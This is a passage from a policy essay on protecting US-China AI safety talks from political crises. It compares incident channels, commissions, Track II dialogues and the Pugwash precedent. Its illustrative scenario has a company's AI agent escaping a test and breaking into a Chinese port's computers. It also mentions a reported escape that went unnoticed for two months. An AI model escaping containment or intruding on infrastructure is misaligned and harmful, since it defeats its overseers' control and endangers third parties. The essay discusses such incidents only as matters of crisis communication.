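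Moving the whole dialogue would free it from the tariff talks, but it would also lose the senior officials and the protection that those talks provide. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Bessent's staff is small and that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI. It also finds that China's foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical skill to direct the agencies that matter. CAISI has the technical skill but little political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head four days into the job.

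Moving only the channel is probably better, since the first person to read an alert should be able to understand it.

### A commission with fixed dates

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for giving notice of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Regular meetings would guard against the kind of neglect that let the Geneva talks lapse.

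Godek and Elmgren take the US–China military maritime agreement as one of their models, which is an odd choice because Beijing has called off those meetings more than once. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The maritime talks met the first two conditions reasonably well, but the two navies never agreed on what the meetings were for. Holding meetings regularly can't resolve that disagreement, and it gives a government something to cancel when it is angry with the other side.

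### An incident channel that somebody answers

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposes a smaller first step in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Agencies on each side would name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system. Elmgren and Koh would have the officers exchange routine messages between emergencies. Their channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts. It would cover sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. It is unclear whether the chatbot's false report about the Chinese cargo ship would qualify.

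Named officers and regular tests would prevent confusion about whom to call and what to say. The existing defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh, so it would be useless for dealing with a fast-moving AI system. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline have also gone unanswered, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Weekly tests wouldn't make anyone answer in a crisis, but they would make silence easier to interpret, because the caller would know that the equipment had worked a few days earlier.

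The channel would cost little beyond round-the-clock staffing. Elmgren and Koh expect American officials to worry that Beijing will demand concessions for joining. They think the best safeguard is for both governments to feel roughly equally threatened, so that neither gains by threatening to close the channel, though no design can guarantee that.

### Keeping the agenda short

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose that specialists from the two countries compare notes instead of negotiating. They would discuss how they test models and how they reduce a few dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons, and errors that could damage power grids. Neither government would make its actions conditional on the other's. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and limits on open models would stay off the agenda. That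 would keep the worst grievances out of the talks, and because neither government would have made any promises, neither could break one in retaliation.

Accounts of the 2024 Geneva session agree that it went badly but disagree about why. MacCarthy and Schonander, like the Carnegie Endowment, blame a mismatch between the delegations, since the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted to talk about export controls. The Asia Society says instead that both sides relied on generalists. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the session "shambolic" on a Brookings podcast in July 2026 and blamed poor preparation, which left the two sides expecting different agendas. If Hass is right, a few weeks of preparatory meetings might have helped as much as a different delegation.

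Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, tried to find out which subjects the United States and China could still discuss productively when relations were bad. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people from unofficial AI talks, to rate twelve subjects from 1 to 5 for value and for the chance of progress. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every subject. The sample was very small and most of the thirteen were Kimmel's own contacts, but it is worrying that the people with experience of official talks were more pessimistic.

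A short agenda also leaves out relief from chip controls, which Beijing wants most, and it can't stop Beijing from using the whole dialogue as a signal. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China views the AI talks as it viewed past climate talks, as both a technical discussion and a "cooperation pillar" of the relationship. The climate talks also had a fairly narrow subject, but Beijing still stopped them over Taiwan.

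Xiao also asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. This would probably make meetings calmer. But talks that depended on such restraint would survive because governments made concessions, and those concessions could become large. Trump and Xi were due to meet four times between May and December 2026, which would have left Washington few suitable weeks to issue a new chip rule.

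### Neutral hosts and international bodies

Xiao also wants scientists to meet online or in third countries, where they can disagree without fearing that attending will make future travel harder. A neutral host removes quarrels over visas and spares each government the embarrassment of hosting its rival during a crisis. But it cannot stop a government from deciding to stay away. Soviet negotiators walked out of Geneva in 1983, though they had no quarrel with Switzerland.

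An international body would offer more protection, because other members could keep meeting if Washington and Beijing fell out, and a government that left would lose its say. At a UN conference in Geneva in 2026, R. David Edelman heard people call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Edelman had doubts, because international organisations may be even slower than national governments, and meetings between governments usually exclude the companies that build AI. The two powers also favour different institutions. China has launched its own AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, and Trump has rejected any "globalist scheme".

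A more modest version would extend an existing promise to more countries. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher writing in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, suggests inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle that humans control nuclear weapons. Beijing or Washington would then find it more awkward to disown the principle during a quarrel with the other. This would protect the principle but not the talks themselves.

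### Unofficial talks

When officials stop meeting, private experts can continue to meet. The longest-running dialogue of this kind on AI and security is between Brookings and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Two foundations, the Berggruen Institute and Minderoo, paid for it, and the teams met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). The dialogue continued through 2025, when officials held no AI session.

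Edelman, one of the participants, says the dialogue rests on "mutual interest", not trust. Its main advantage is that governments have "total deniability". Experts can try out an idea, and officials can adopt or ignore it without having proposed anything. Edelman, who has also worked in government, adds that officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. But Edelman admits that the state of the wider relationship has been one of the dialogue's main difficulties. Hass says some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then progress comes in jumps.

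The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together more scientists than security experts. Participants issued joint statements at Ditchley Park in England in 2023 and in Beijing and Venice in 2024. The Beijing statement proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, or deceiving their developers. The signers include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

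Some unofficial talks involve governments more closely. In August 2026, the Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department hosted a Track 1.5 meeting of about 40 people in Beijing, according to Beijing Review's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). Participants called for more cooperation in six areas, including AI. Other unofficial talks cover subjects that officials avoid. The eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing in October 2025, covered semiconductors, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025).

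### Whether unofficial talks have changed policy

The Lima statement of November 2024, in which Xi and Biden endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, is the best candidate for a case of experts influencing the two governments. *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, by Webster and Hass, had recommended the topic after the leaders promised AI talks in 2023, and Hass belongs to the Brookings dialogue. But this order of events doesn't prove that the experts caused the agreement. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) credits "a year of grinding diplomacy". The Pentagon had also committed itself to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy at the time, later led the American team in the Brookings dialogue, as he told a Brookings (2025) audience, so the experts may have got the idea from the government.

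The dialogue's most tangible product is a shared glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the value lay in learning why the two sides define terms differently. By June 2026 the teams had produced three reports on terminology. If the glossary reached the negotiators, it had little visible effect, since the two governments could not agree on a name for the technology in September.

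The influence of the scientists' red lines is harder to trace. In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a framework that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Beijing statement had covered both subjects, but by then so had many other documents. Yao and some other Chinese participants have good connections in Beijing, so influence there is plausible. The Asia Society reports that American officials, including CAISI's, had not seriously engaged with China's AI safety community. Unofficial talks can keep people acquainted while official ones are suspended, but so far nobody has shown that they influenced either government.

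### The Pugwash precedent

Supporters of unofficial talks often point to the Pugwash conferences. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The meetings became regular and continued through the Berlin and Cuban crises.

At an unofficial conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests with fewer foreign inspectors. The idea entered the official Soviet position that December, when Khrushchev offered Kennedy three of the stations on Soviet soil, but it didn't settle the dispute over inspections.

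The larger claim made for Pugwash is that it helped change Soviet policy on missile defence. From 1964 American scientists used the meetings to argue that defences would provoke the other side into building more missiles. Soviet officials were unconvinced at first, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Johnson that defences saved lives and so could hardly be the problem. Within four years the Soviet government was pressing for the ABM treaty. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists considerable credit for the change.

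Other explanations fit as well. Moscow's own system was expensive and unimpressive, and the United States had begun to build one that might have been better. Historians have also shown that both governments watched the conferences and tried to steer them. Soviet scientists needed permission to attend and often defended the official line, so it can be hard to tell whether Pugwash persuaded Moscow or gave it a discreet place to test ideas. Participants wrote many of the early accounts and had reason to overstate their own contribution.

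Pugwash had better access to the US government than the AI dialogues seem to have. Jerome Wiesner attended its Moscow conference in late 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. If that access explains Pugwash's influence, the AI dialogues need members who are about to enter government at least as much as members who have just left it.

### An AI accident during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose that in January 2027 Washington approves the arms package and Chinese forces begin exercises around Taiwan. At 9 a.m. on a Friday in Washington, 10 p.m. in Beijing, an American company discovers that one of its AI agents has escaped from a test and entered the computers of a container port at Ningbo, on the coast north of Taiwan. The port's cranes have stopped. Chinese commanders may suspect that the United States is disrupting their supplies.

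The table follows a warning through two versions of the incident channel. The times are invented, and they are Beijing time.

| Stage | Channel run by trade officials | Channel run by a standing technical office |
|---|---|---|
| The company reports the escape | CAISI takes the call and looks for the right person at the Treasury | A CAISI engineer on duty in the office takes the call |
| Washington sends a warning | Saturday, 7 a.m., after Bessent has consulted the White House and intelligence agencies | Friday, 11 p.m., because the duty officer has standing permission to send a first notice |
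| Beijing reads it | Vice-Premier He Lifeng's staff look for somebody who understands it | An engineer at the Cyberspace Administration calls the port |
| The armed forces hear of it | He can take it straight to the top leadership | The engineer has to persuade several layers of superiors |
| Beijing replies | Saturday evening, with political authority | A receipt within minutes; an official answer later, or never |

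The trade officials' version is most likely to fail in Washington, where nine hours pass before anyone sends the message. By then the port's staff may have traced the intruder to American servers, and the warning would look like an excuse. Beijing might also wonder whether Bessent, who is bargaining with He over tariffs, has left something out.

A technical office is faster but easier to overrule. During a crisis the White House might insist on approving every message to China, which would cancel the duty officer's standing permission. Beijing might order its engineers not to reply, as the Chinese military declined the American defence secretary's call during the balloon dispute. Even a prompt reply could come from someone the generals do not know.

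In both versions, the hardest problem is that Beijing wants to know whether Washington sent the agent deliberately, but Elmgren and Koh would keep questions of blame out of their channel. Washington could easily send a message calling it an accident, but an attacker would send the same message. Instructions for shutting the agent down would be more convincing, especially if they worked, because an attacker would not want to stop its own attack. They might also reveal how the company controls its models, so American officials would have to decide in advance how much they were willing to disclose.

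Using both routes makes the most sense. The technical office would send a bare warning at once, and Bessent would call He as soon as possible to confirm it. Neither would help if the company took two months to notice the escape, as OpenAI did in Australia.

### The case against protecting the talks

All these proposals assume that the talks deserve protection, which some people doubt. One worry is that protection makes the talks powerless, because politicians leave a dialogue alone when it can't commit them to anything. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where those who understand advanced models often lack power and those with power can't evaluate the models. Moving the talks further from politics would widen this gap. Supporters can answer that comparing safety tests or passing on a warning needs little authority. That seems right for modest exchanges,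 but the Ningbo example suggests that even a warning must eventually reach someone with power.

Critics also say that insulated talks reward bad conduct. If Beijing could blockade Taiwan and attend a friendly session on AI safety the next day, it would face a smaller penalty for the blockade. Nixon had this in mind when he called arms talks a "safety valve". But a channel that prevents accidents is not a favour to Beijing, and Washington can punish it with sanctions, arms sales and chip controls. Suspending talks has also rarely changed the other side's policy, as China's experience over Taiwan suggests. The objection is stronger when one side gains much more than the other, for instance if American experts taught Chinese experts how to make Chinese models more reliable.

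Talks can also be a way to delay action. Kimmel reports that hawks argue long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, and that in some areas Beijing wants that delay. Kimmel adds that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as looking responsible or putting off binding rules. This is hard to rule out, since a sincere but slow dialogue looks much like an insincere one. Deadlines would help to tell them apart, and the lack of any public sign of the November 2026 session is not encouraging. However, the talks didn't stop Washington from tightening chip controls that same month. The talks would do more harm if Congress or a regulator delayed domestic safety rules while waiting for Beijing.

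The last objection is that separate talks give up leverage. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks instead that keeping the subjects apart protects American leverage. According to Domino Theory, he believes Beijing sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions, and he wants a narrow safety dialogue alongside tighter export controls. The Carnegie Endowment also says Washington should reject any deal that trades "chips for safety". Chinese officials would see this as the one-sided arrangement that Wang Yi complained about, since Washington would get its safety talks and keep its controls.

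For now, neither side seems to lose much by not making such a trade. NCAFP (2026), a report from a working group of the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, judges that a bargain with major concessions would probably be too politically damaging for both governments. It adds that Beijing is ambivalent even about buying the H200 chips that Trump has offered, partly because they could create new security weaknesses for China.

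That could change if AI became dangerous enough for the two governments to want real limits on it. An agreement on computing power would probably have to cover chip controls too. MacCarthy and Schonander would handle such questions in separate negotiations. But the governments would still have to combine the two sets of talks before signing, and a dispute over chips could then stop both.
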